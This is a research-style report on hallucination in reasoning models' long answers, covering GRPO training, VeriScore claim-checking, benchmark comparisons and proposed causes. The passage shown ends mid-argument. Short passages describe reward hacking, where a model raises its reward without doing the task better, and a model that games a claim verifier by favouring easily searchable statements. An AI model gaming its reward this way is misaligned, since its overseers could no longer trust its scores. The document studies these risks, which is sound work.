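# Claim-checking rewards and hallucination in the long answers of reasoning models

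## Background: how reasoning models are trained and how long answers are checked

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its own model, R1, in January 2025. Developers train these models mostly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the final answer, and the gains in those fields have been large. But several groups, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, have found that reasoning models put more unsupported statements into long answers than comparable models without reasoning training.

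One way to address hallucination is to use a fact-checker during training. A claim verifier is an automatic system that compares the statements in a text with retrieved documents, and its verdicts can become part of the model's reward. Whether this works depends a good deal on how the model is trained and how its claims are checked.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Most of what a model can later recall without a search engine comes from this stage.

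The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. For a reasoning model, the examples contain long chains of thought. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a few thousand such examples to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and an update to the network makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. On a maths problem, the model has to put its result in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the known solution. On a programming problem, the computer runs the code against test cases. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) gives the simplest form of this verifiable-answer reward: 1 if the final answer matches, 0 if it does not. R1's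 training also rewarded correct formatting and keeping to one language, but nothing in this stage tested the content of the reasoning, so a chain of thought with a wrong date in it could still receive the full accuracy reward if the final number was right.

R1 went through the cycle twice. After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek selected the best outputs, mixed them with ordinary non-reasoning examples (about 800,000 in all, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024)) and fine-tuned the model again. The second round added reward models, neural networks that estimate how helpful or harmless an answer is. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. The same worry applies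 to a claim verifier, because it also consists of language models.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard way companies train their flagship models, and describes two shortcuts. The first is to skip fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart to R1. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The second is distillation, in which a strong reasoning model writes out its reasoning on many questions and developers fine-tune a smaller model on that text, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way from Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

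Many of the "reasoning models" in hallucination tests are distilled models, which learned from another model's text and never received a reward of their own. Reinforcement learning can therefore have affected their facts only indirectly, through that text. The most common comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, but V3 is not an earlier version of R1. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so a gap between them reflects differences in their later training, of which the verifiable-answer reward is only one part.

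### GRPO, the advantage and the KL penalty

Most of the experiments on factual reasoning use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains an additional network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with each other. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage:

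$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to each answer's advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving a probability. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

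In this basic form, all the tokens of an answer share one advantage, so training reinforces a false sentence in a correct solution as much as the steps that made the solution correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference between graded rewards into a large advantage. This is hardly a problem when rewards are only 1 or 0. If four long answers have factual scores of 0.70, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.68, the best is only 0.03 above the mean, which could easily be noise in the checker. Yet its advantage is about 1.34, not far below the 1.73 that a right answer gets among three wrong ones. Chen and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide, which would keep the advantage at 0.03.

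The GRPO objective also contains a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It keeps the model near a reference model, commonly the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. For each token, let $x$ be the probability under the reference model divided by the probability under the current one. The penalty is

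$$\beta\,(x - \ln x - 1)$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability, $x$ is 0.5 and the bracket comes to about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much this counts. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and only 0.001 in the R1 work, where the penalty for that doubled token would be about 0.0002, tiny beside an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps the anchor itself moved about 25 times. With settings like these the penalty mainly prevents sudden jumps, and the model can still end up a long way from where it began. Nor does the penalty single out facts: a shift in the probability of a date counts exactly as much as the same shift for the word "therefore".

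### Why a long answer has no answer key

A request such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" has thousands of good answers, which share few sentences and need not share the same facts. A response can't be checked by comparing it with a stored solution or by running it. A single yes-or-no verdict also fits badly, because one response can contain both true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into about 35 separate facts each and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

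Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, which is too expensive for a training run that produces many thousands of answers. Using another language model as the judge costs little, but Chen and colleagues consider even the best models unreliable at this, since the judge is prone to the same factual errors as the model it judges. The remaining option is to split the answer into small statements and look each one up.

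### Checking claims with VeriScore

Min and colleagues established the method with FActScore, which breaks a biography into atomic facts (short statements that each contain one piece of information) and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, applied the method to other subjects by using Google Search instead of Wikipedia, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes.

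Both tools treat everything in a text as checkable, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore to avoid this, and it has since become the usual tool for this kind of work. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used it as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking. VeriScore has three steps.

1. Extraction. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence for context, and lists the verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state together with the details that pin it down, such as time and place. The context lets the model replace "she" with a name, so that each claim stands alone.
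2. Retrieval. The program sends each claim, word for word, to Google Search and keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results.
3. Judgement. A language model decides whether the results support the claim. Every part has to hold: "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" fails if the search results bear out the founder and the year but not the place.

Three annotators compared the claim lists of VeriScore and SAFE and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore's last step, judging the claims against search results, is weaker. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers using the same search results that VeriScore uses. These people found 55% of the claims supported and 2.8% contradicted, and the search results were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive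 cases into one category, "unsupported".

An unsupported claim need not be false. Song and colleagues manually checked 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of them unsupported, and found no direct evidence against the unsupported ones. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned the two things together, and the snippets gave too little background to settle the matter. Long claims that link causes to effects also tend to be judged unsupported, while short encyclopaedic ones are easily judged supported. This caveat applies to every hallucination rate based on VeriScore. It is more serious when the verdicts are used as a reward, because a model could then earn more reward by sticking to the kind of statement that search snippets repeat.

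### Precision, detail level and win rate

Papers on this topic often report three numbers. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and the hallucination rate of a long answer is one minus that share. The detail level is the number of supported claims. The win rate comes from a language-model judge. Chen and colleagues show GPT-4o two answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the same model before that training, and count how often it prefers the trained model's answer. A win rate of 50% means the judge prefers each model equally often. The judge doesn't look anything up, so the win rate measures helpfulness and gives little information about whether the answers are true.

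Suppose an answer about Marie Curie makes ten claims. Seven are correct and easy to find: her birth in Warsaw in 1867, her marriage to Pierre Curie in 1895, their discovery of polonium in 1898, her share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, her 1911 prize in Chemistry, her professorship at the University of Paris, and her mobile X-ray units in the First World War. One gives the year of her death as 1936 instead of 1934. The last two do not appear in the search results: that she kept a photograph of Warsaw on her laboratory desk, and that she played the piano in the evenings while writing her doctorate. Precision is 70% and the detail level is 7. The hallucination rate is 30%, although only one of the three unsupported claims is demonstrably wrong.

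If the model had stopped after the first three claims, precision would have been 100% and the detail level 3. Precision alone therefore favours saying less, as Min and colleagues noted of their own score. It also favours abstention, where a model says "I don't know" or leaves out a claim it would otherwise guess. FActScore drops the prompts that a model declines to answer.

VeriScore addresses this problem by combining precision with recall, which it defines as the number of supported claims divided by a constant $K$, capped at 1. Its final score, $F_1@K$, is their harmonic mean. Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of question, using 26 for biographies, whereas *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 64 on its long-form tests. The Curie answer scores 0.39 with $K = 26$ and 0.19 with $K = 64$, so $F_1$ scores from different papers are hard to compare.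 Chen and colleagues regard $K$ as semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead.

### The tests

Four collections of prompts for long answers and two of short questions come up repeatedly.

- LongFact contains questions that GPT-4 wrote about objects and concepts in 38 topics, each of which calls for several paragraphs.
- Biography is Min and colleagues' set of 183 requests for the life of a named person with a Wikipedia page.
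- FactBench takes prompts that real users sent to chatbots; *FactBench* (2024) concentrates on those where a web search can check the response and where models often go wrong.
- Factory is a large set of difficult prompts that people have vetted, on which leading models reached only about 40% precision, according to Chen and colleagues.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, selected to be hard for GPT-4.
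- PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house set of short questions about people, whose results appear in the safety documents that the company publishes with its models.

Chen and colleagues add two smaller long-answer sets, FAVA and AlpacaFact, to the first four and average over all six.

On short questions, the hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly. SimpleQA grades abstentions separately, as "not attempted". Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels and redundant questions in SimpleQA and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*.

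Short questions are easier to grade than long answers, but a model's answers to them may not match what it says in a long answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions in isolation and as part of a larger request, and found systematic disagreement between the answers. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the answer a fact appeared, and one error made the next more likely. Similarly, Min and colleagues had found that later facts in biographies were markedly less accurate than early ones.

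## Evidence that reasoning models state more false facts

Researchers who write that reasoning models hallucinate more may mean that the models abstain less and so answer more questions wrongly, that they put more claims into each answer, or that each claim is more likely to be wrong. All of these raise the number of false statements a reader meets, but only a higher error rate per claim means that a given statement deserves less trust. A model that abstains less or writes more will usually produce more true statements too. The published figures mix these effects, though simple arithmetic can usually separate them, at least roughly.

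### OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini on short questions

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document published with the models, reports that o3 answered 33% of PersonQA questions wrongly, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%.

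| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

OpenAI published only the "correct" and "wrong" columns. The last column assumes that a model abstained on every question it got neither right nor wrong. OpenAI's own wording leaves some doubt about this, because it describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the accuracy figures left out abstentions, however, each model's correct and wrong shares should add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also supports the assumption, at least for SimpleQA. There the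 company splits o4-mini's results into 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions. (These differ a little from the April figures because OpenAI had tested the model again.)

PersonQA has no such published breakdown. OpenAI may have calculated accuracy over all questions but the hallucination rate over only the attempted ones. If so, o1 attempted about 56% of the questions and got 84% of those right, while o3 attempted about 88% and got 67% of those right. Either way, o3 attempted many more questions than o1 and got a smaller share of them right.

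OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims as well as more hallucinated ones. On a test of short questions, making more claims mostly has to mean abstaining less, and the PersonQA results are consistent with that. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 had kept o1's error rate of about 25% per attempt, its 92 attempts would have produced 23 wrong answers. It gave 33, so about 7 of the 17 additional errors come from attempting more questions and about 10 from a higher error rate per attempt.

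The fall in success rate on attempted questions, from 75% for o1 to 64% for o3, doesn't show that o3 knew less. A model that abstains sensibly skips the questions it finds hardest. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the additional ones right, and those harder questions alone would explain the fall. The totals don't show which questions each model skipped, so they can't confirm this. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. It was more confident about o4-mini, whose poor results it attributed to smaller models having less world knowledge.

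A more basic limit of this evidence is that o1 is itself a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show how either model compares with one that doesn't reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes that comparison for the short questions in SimpleQA, where o3 made fewer errors than the non-reasoning GPT-4o. GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong, while o3, retested, got 54% right and 46% wrong.

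### Long answers from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1

Long answers leave more room for error because the model determines how much they include. Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind before training a model of their own. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with the non-reasoning Qwen-2.5-32B. They used VeriScore to check the answers on six long-answer tests.

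Precision fell on all six tests for both pairs of models. The drops ranged from 7.5 percentage points (R1 on Factory) to 16.9 points (QwQ on LongFact).

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | All claims (estimate) | Unsupported claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 43 | 21 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 71 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 56 | 25 |
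| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 60 | 33 |

Chen and colleagues reported the precision and the number of supported claims. Dividing the number of supported claims by the precision gives a rough total number of claims, and subtracting the supported claims from that total gives a rough number of unsupported claims.

This estimate is biased upwards because averaging precision scores gives short and long answers equal weight. For a third model in the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues also counted the unsupported claims, which gives an idea of the bias. Division gives about 52 claims per answer, about 29 of them unsupported, while the actual counts were about 46 and 22. The estimates may therefore be 10–15% too high for all claims and perhaps 30% too high for unsupported ones. They are useful for comparing two models only if the bias is similar for both.

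For QwQ, the difference is much larger than the likely bias. It made roughly two-thirds more claims than Qwen-2.5-32B, and only about one in five of the additional claims were supported. Unsupported claims more than doubled, from about 21 to about 44. At Qwen-2.5-32B's error rate, about 35 of QwQ's 71 claims would have been unsupported. On this estimate, longer answers account for about 14 of the 23 additional unsupported claims, and a higher error rate accounts for the other 9. OpenAI's explanation for o3 therefore accounts for only part of QwQ's increase.

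It describes R1 poorly. R1 made fewer supported claims than V3, and its estimated total of 60 claims is too close to V3's 56 to show which model made more, given the bias. R1 seems to have replaced some of V3's true statements with unsupported ones while writing about as much. The loss was clearest on biographies, where supported claims fell from 24.0 to 19.0 per answer and precision fell from 39.8% to 31.8%. Of the three possible meanings of "hallucinates more", only a higher error rate per claim clearly applies to R1.

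GPT-4o, judging without looking anything up, still preferred the reasoning models' answers. QwQ had an average win rate of 68% against Qwen-2.5-32B, and R1 had 55% against V3. A person who doesn't check the facts, or a reward model trained on such judgements, might well have the same preference.

The main reservation about these results is that VeriScore also marks a claim unsupported when the search results are inconclusive. A reasoning model that makes more elaborate claims could therefore lose precision even if all of them were true. Chen and colleagues did not have people verify any of the answers because of the cost, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Claims that are harder to look up could explain part of the 10- and 13-point drops, but they seem unlikely to explain them fully, since precision also fell on biographies, where the claims are mostly names, dates and posts.

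### Why R1 scores higher than V3 on SimpleQA

The two DeepSeek models rank in the opposite order on SimpleQA, where R1 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly and V3 answered 23.8% in one published comparison. Both results can be right, because the two kinds of test count different things and differ in who chooses the facts.

SimpleQA scores of this kind measure the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer counts the same as an abstention, so a model can raise its score by guessing more often. Factual precision tends to be higher when a model makes fewer claims. A model that is more willing to make claims it is unsure of could therefore do better on SimpleQA and worse on precision without any change in what it knows.

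The choice of facts probably matters more. A SimpleQA question asks for one fact, and the model can spend its whole chain of thought listing candidate answers and checking them against what else it remembers. In a long answer, the model chooses which facts to include and makes about 60 claims. It can't give each claim that much attention, and it may include details it would have doubted if asked about them directly.

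A made-up example shows how a reasoning model could recall more facts than another model and still write a less reliable biography. Suppose there are 40 facts that someone could ask about a minor chemist. On short questions, one model recalls 10 of them (25%), and a model that reasons first recalls 12 (30%). When both write a biography, the first model includes 9 facts it can recall and 3 wrong guesses, for a precision of 75%. The reasoning model includes 8 facts it can recall and 6 wrong guesses, for a precision of 57%.

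No one has shown that this happens inside R1, but it fits the mismatch that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found between models' short and long answers. It also means that a good SimpleQA score is weak evidence that a model's long answers are accurate.

### Twelve models on three hallucination tests

The comparison by Li and Ng covers more models than Chen and colleagues' but has weaker measurements. They took six pairs of models. Two are the pairs in Chen and colleagues' paper, and the other four set a model distilled from R1 against a standard Qwen or Llama model of the same size. They used three tests:

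- TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a version of GPT-3 that its developers fine-tuned for the purpose judges whether each answer is truthful.
- HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, which GPT-4 judges in the same way.
- HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and the model has to pick the correct one.

Li and Ng concluded that hallucination rises dramatically after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. R1 did score lower than V3, though "dramatically" is a strong word for some of the differences. R1 was truthful on 45.2% of TruthfulQA and 51.1% of HalluQA, while V3 was truthful on 53.0% and 59.1%. On HaluEval-QA, R1 picked the right answer 51.8% of the time and V3 70.6%.

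The distilled models' scores on HaluEval-QA are hard to take at face value. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 14.6%, but each question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge should score near that. To score 11.6% through bad judgement alone, a model would have to recognise the right answer most of the time and then pick the other.

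Formatting failures are a more likely explanation. Li and Ng told the models to put only the final answer between special tags. A model that wrote its answer elsewhere, rephrased it, or ran out of space before finishing its reasoning would presumably have received no credit. They examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and one of their error categories included incomplete outputs and mismatches between the model's answer and the reference. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's readable answers were correct only as often as chance, its score of 11.6% implies that about 23% of its answers were readable. If they were correct more often than that, the readable share was smaller.

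The non-reasoning models may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (38.4%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (36.7%) also scored below chance. Readers can't tell from scores like these how much of the gap between a distilled model and its counterpart comes from false beliefs. The scores do suggest that distilled models follow answer formats badly, which is a separate problem.

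The 200 questions are more informative about R1 itself. Most of the errors began with a wrong step in the chain of thought. The next most common were wrong final answers after correct reasoning, and in some other cases R1 reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. But Li and Ng sampled only questions where R1 failed and V3 succeeded. Because the sample leaves out questions where R1 succeeded and V3 failed, it can't show whether reasoning did more harm than good.

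Their larger results table also contains an exception to their conclusion. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, with 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval-QA, and 56.0% against 53.1% on HalluQA. The two models may differ in much besides reasoning, so this is not a clean test of its effect, but it suggests that a reasoning model need not do worse than a non-reasoning one from the same company.

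### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara, an AI company, runs a different kind of test, in which a model summarises a passage and an automatic classifier looks for content that the passage doesn't contain. The task requires no factual knowledge. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports one set of results that fits the pattern above, with hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1, 3.9% for DeepSeek's general model and 1.5% for GPT-4o.

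This rate is the share of summaries with any unsupported content, so it rises with length even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 4 claims has about a 4% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 claims has about a 14% chance. Length alone could in principle explain R1's result, but R1's summaries would have to contain nearly four times as many claims.

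There is some evidence that R1 writes longer summaries than V3. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) describes a dialogue about an accident. The reference summary gave only the location and the fact that no one had died. V3's summary was close to it, while R1's also listed the participants and their emotional reactions. The paper argues that step-by-step reasoning can increase both verbosity and the risk of factual errors. But one illustrative example can't show how much of Vectara's gap comes from length.

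OpenAI's models are again an exception. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that the reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, had a hallucination rate of 0.795% on Vectara's test, about half of GPT-4o's 1.49%.

### OpenAI's long-answer tests of o3 and GPT-5

The strongest evidence that a reasoning model can get a larger share of its claims wrong comes from OpenAI, which published it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company tested models on the biography prompts from FActScore and on LongFact, which it split into questions about concepts and questions about objects such as people and places. The grader was o3 with a web browser. One instance of o3 listed all the factual claims in an answer, and other instances marked each claim true, false or unsure, working in batches of ten.

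GPT-5 came in two main forms, the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows the percentage of the models' claims that were wrong when they could not browse the web.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
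| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

On these tests, o3's claims were wrong four to seven times as often as GPT-4o's. This is a larger relative gap than Chen and colleagues found, and it can't come from o3 writing more, because the error rate is per claim. One weakness is that o3 graded its own answers, but any leniency towards its own mistakes should have narrowed the gap.

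OpenAI's absolute rates are not comparable with VeriScore's. Chen and colleagues found 25% of V3's claims on LongFact unsupported, whereas the OpenAI chart has no model above 10% on that test. The grading methods differ in several ways. For example, OpenAI's graders had a separate label for claims they were unsure about. Both groups found a difference in the same direction using different models and graders, so the 2025 finding is less likely to be an artifact of VeriScore.

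o3's disadvantage nearly disappeared when OpenAI measured errors with web search on, using prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer and GPT-4o averaged 6.8, which implies totals of about 8.8 and 7.8. So o3 made more claims at about the same error rate, as OpenAI had suggested in April. It's unclear whether the difference from the memory-only tests is due to search or to the easier mix of questions. Search clearly helps with biographies: in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, o3's error rate on them is 5.7%, down from 24.2% without browsing.

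For the production conversations, OpenAI's grader was a language model with web access, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans had. This suggests that the grader is good at finding errors, though OpenAI was assessing its own grader on its own products.

The gap between OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models closed with GPT-5. From memory, gpt-5-thinking was about level with gpt-5-main on LongFact and had roughly half its error rate on biographies. On the ChatGPT prompts, it got 4.5% of claims wrong, against 9.6% for gpt-5-main. Its answers to those prompts averaged 7.2 correct claims, slightly fewer than o3's but more than gpt-5-main's 5.9, so it didn't reduce errors by saying very little. The GPT-5 system card gives similar counts only for these prompts,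 so the model may have given less detail on LongFact or biographies.

OpenAI wrote that reducing hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training, and that it concentrated on open-ended, fact-seeking prompts. It did not say which rewards it used, so GPT-5 is not evidence for any particular method. GPT-5 still does somewhat worse than GPT-4o on LongFact when answering from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes *Nature* on this gap for the questions about people and places, where GPT-5 had an error rate of 1.4% and GPT-4o 1.1%. The 0.3-point difference is small compared with o3's error rate of 7.9%.

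Part of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The error rate fell much less for the larger gpt-5-thinking, which got 40% wrong compared with o3's 46%. It abstained on only about 5% of questions (the share left after right and wrong answers).

### Whether the finding still holds in 2026

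The 2025 finding that reasoning models state more false facts no longer holds as a general rule. QwQ, R1 and o3 were all less accurate per claim than non-reasoning models on long answers from memory, and there is little reason to doubt those results. But by August 2025, gpt-5-thinking was about as accurate as its non-reasoning counterpart, and more accurate on some prompts, so reasoning before answering does not have to reduce accuracy. It is harder to tell whether other developers have managed the same, because they rarely publish figures that allow the comparison.

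OpenAI's most recent figures on long answers show further progress. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with an adjustable amount of thinking, cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default in ChatGPT. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cut them by over 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and by about 30% both on prompts typical of fact-heavy conversations and on conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI picked all the prompts to be hard and warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use. The comparison is also between one default model and the next, so it can't show whether the same model makes fewer errors when it thinks for longer.

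Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) concern short questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of the model's system card, it answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, built from facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly and said it was "unsure" on 55.2%. By contrast, o3 hardly ever abstained on SimpleQA, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. The short format and R1's reversal on SimpleQA are both reasons not to treat these scores as evidence about Claude's long answers.

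Vectara's later results show hallucination rates for reasoning models many times higher than the 1.4% it had found for GPT-5 a few months earlier. Xpert Scientific (2024), in a page last updated in December 2025, lists 10.8% for GPT-5.2 at its high setting, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.2% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. Models from several developers are unlikely to have become that much worse, so the test probably became harder. The list has no figures for non-reasoning models on the same version of the test, so it doesn't show how reasoning affects the rate.

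The cleanest comparison is between a single model with thinking on and off, because it removes the differences in training that complicate every pair above. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) did this with DeepSeek-V3.1, using 39 questions on rarely mentioned facts, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League, and four runs of each model. V3.1 got 32.1% of them wrong with thinking off and 28.8% with thinking on, and it never abstained in either mode. Updated versions of V3 and R1 got 22.4% and 25.0% wrong on the same questions. The standard deviations across runs were between 3 and 5 points, so both differences could be due to chance. Independent tests that compare 2026 models this way on long answers are still hard to find, so most of the evidence for recent improvement comes from the companies that sell the models.

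## Why training on checkable answers might raise false claims

Comparisons of released models show that QwQ, R1 and o3 got more of their claims wrong than non-reasoning models did. They can't show why, because the models in each pair differ in more than their reinforcement learning. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be true. Most depend on an untested assumption, usually that what happens on the training task carries over to long factual answers. The most informative evidence comes from experiments that change a single part of one model's training, but the ones that bear on causes used short questions.

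### Neglect of factual accuracy

Chen and colleagues offer the simplest explanation, though only as a hypothesis. Their argument is below, with one unstated step filled in as step 3.

1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly targets maths and code.
2. The rewards for those tasks don't depend on whether the model gets facts about the world right.
3. The updates still change the whole network, including whatever it uses to recall facts.
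4. So factual accuracy can fall without any loss of reward, and nothing in the training corrects it.

It follows only that accuracy can fall. Neglect removes a safeguard against false statements, but it doesn't push a model towards them. Undirected changes might still make a model less accurate, since there are many more ways to get a date wrong than right, but accuracy should then fall wherever the model relies on memory. R1 does better than V3 on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions, where Yao and colleagues measured 79.0% for R1 and 76.8% for V3. These results don't fit a general loss of knowledge.

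Yao and colleagues tested whether models whose parameters changed more during reasoning training also lost more factual knowledge, as they should if training simply overwrote facts. They averaged the absolute change in each parameter between a starting model and its reasoning version. This average was nearly 300 times as large for the reasoning model GLM-Z1-32B as for DeepMath-Zero, a small model trained on maths by reinforcement learning alone. Yet GLM-Z1-32B gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1. This counts against the idea that more change means more forgetting, although the average is a crude measure because small changes in a consistent direction can alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

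Reinforcement learning does not necessarily damage recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) presents GRPO training on factual questions as a way to help a model recall knowledge it already has, and its test sets exclude facts that appear in the training data. If this is right, the choice of training questions matters more than the training method.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 is consistent with neglect, since the gap closed when the company made open-ended factual questions a focus of training. However, training for accuracy should improve accuracy whatever caused the problem, so this result doesn't show that neglect was the cause. Neglect seems most useful for explaining why ordinary reasoning training didn't remove the errors, but something else must explain why they increased.

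### Lost abstention

A second explanation does include a push in the wrong direction.

1. The verifiable-answer reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. A guess has some chance of being correct.
3. So guessing earns more on average than abstaining, and training favours it.
4. The habit of guessing carries over from maths to factual questions and long answers.

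When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with probability $p$ of getting a question right has an expected reward of $p$ for answering. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even when $p$ is 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves more generally that abstaining is never a model's best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

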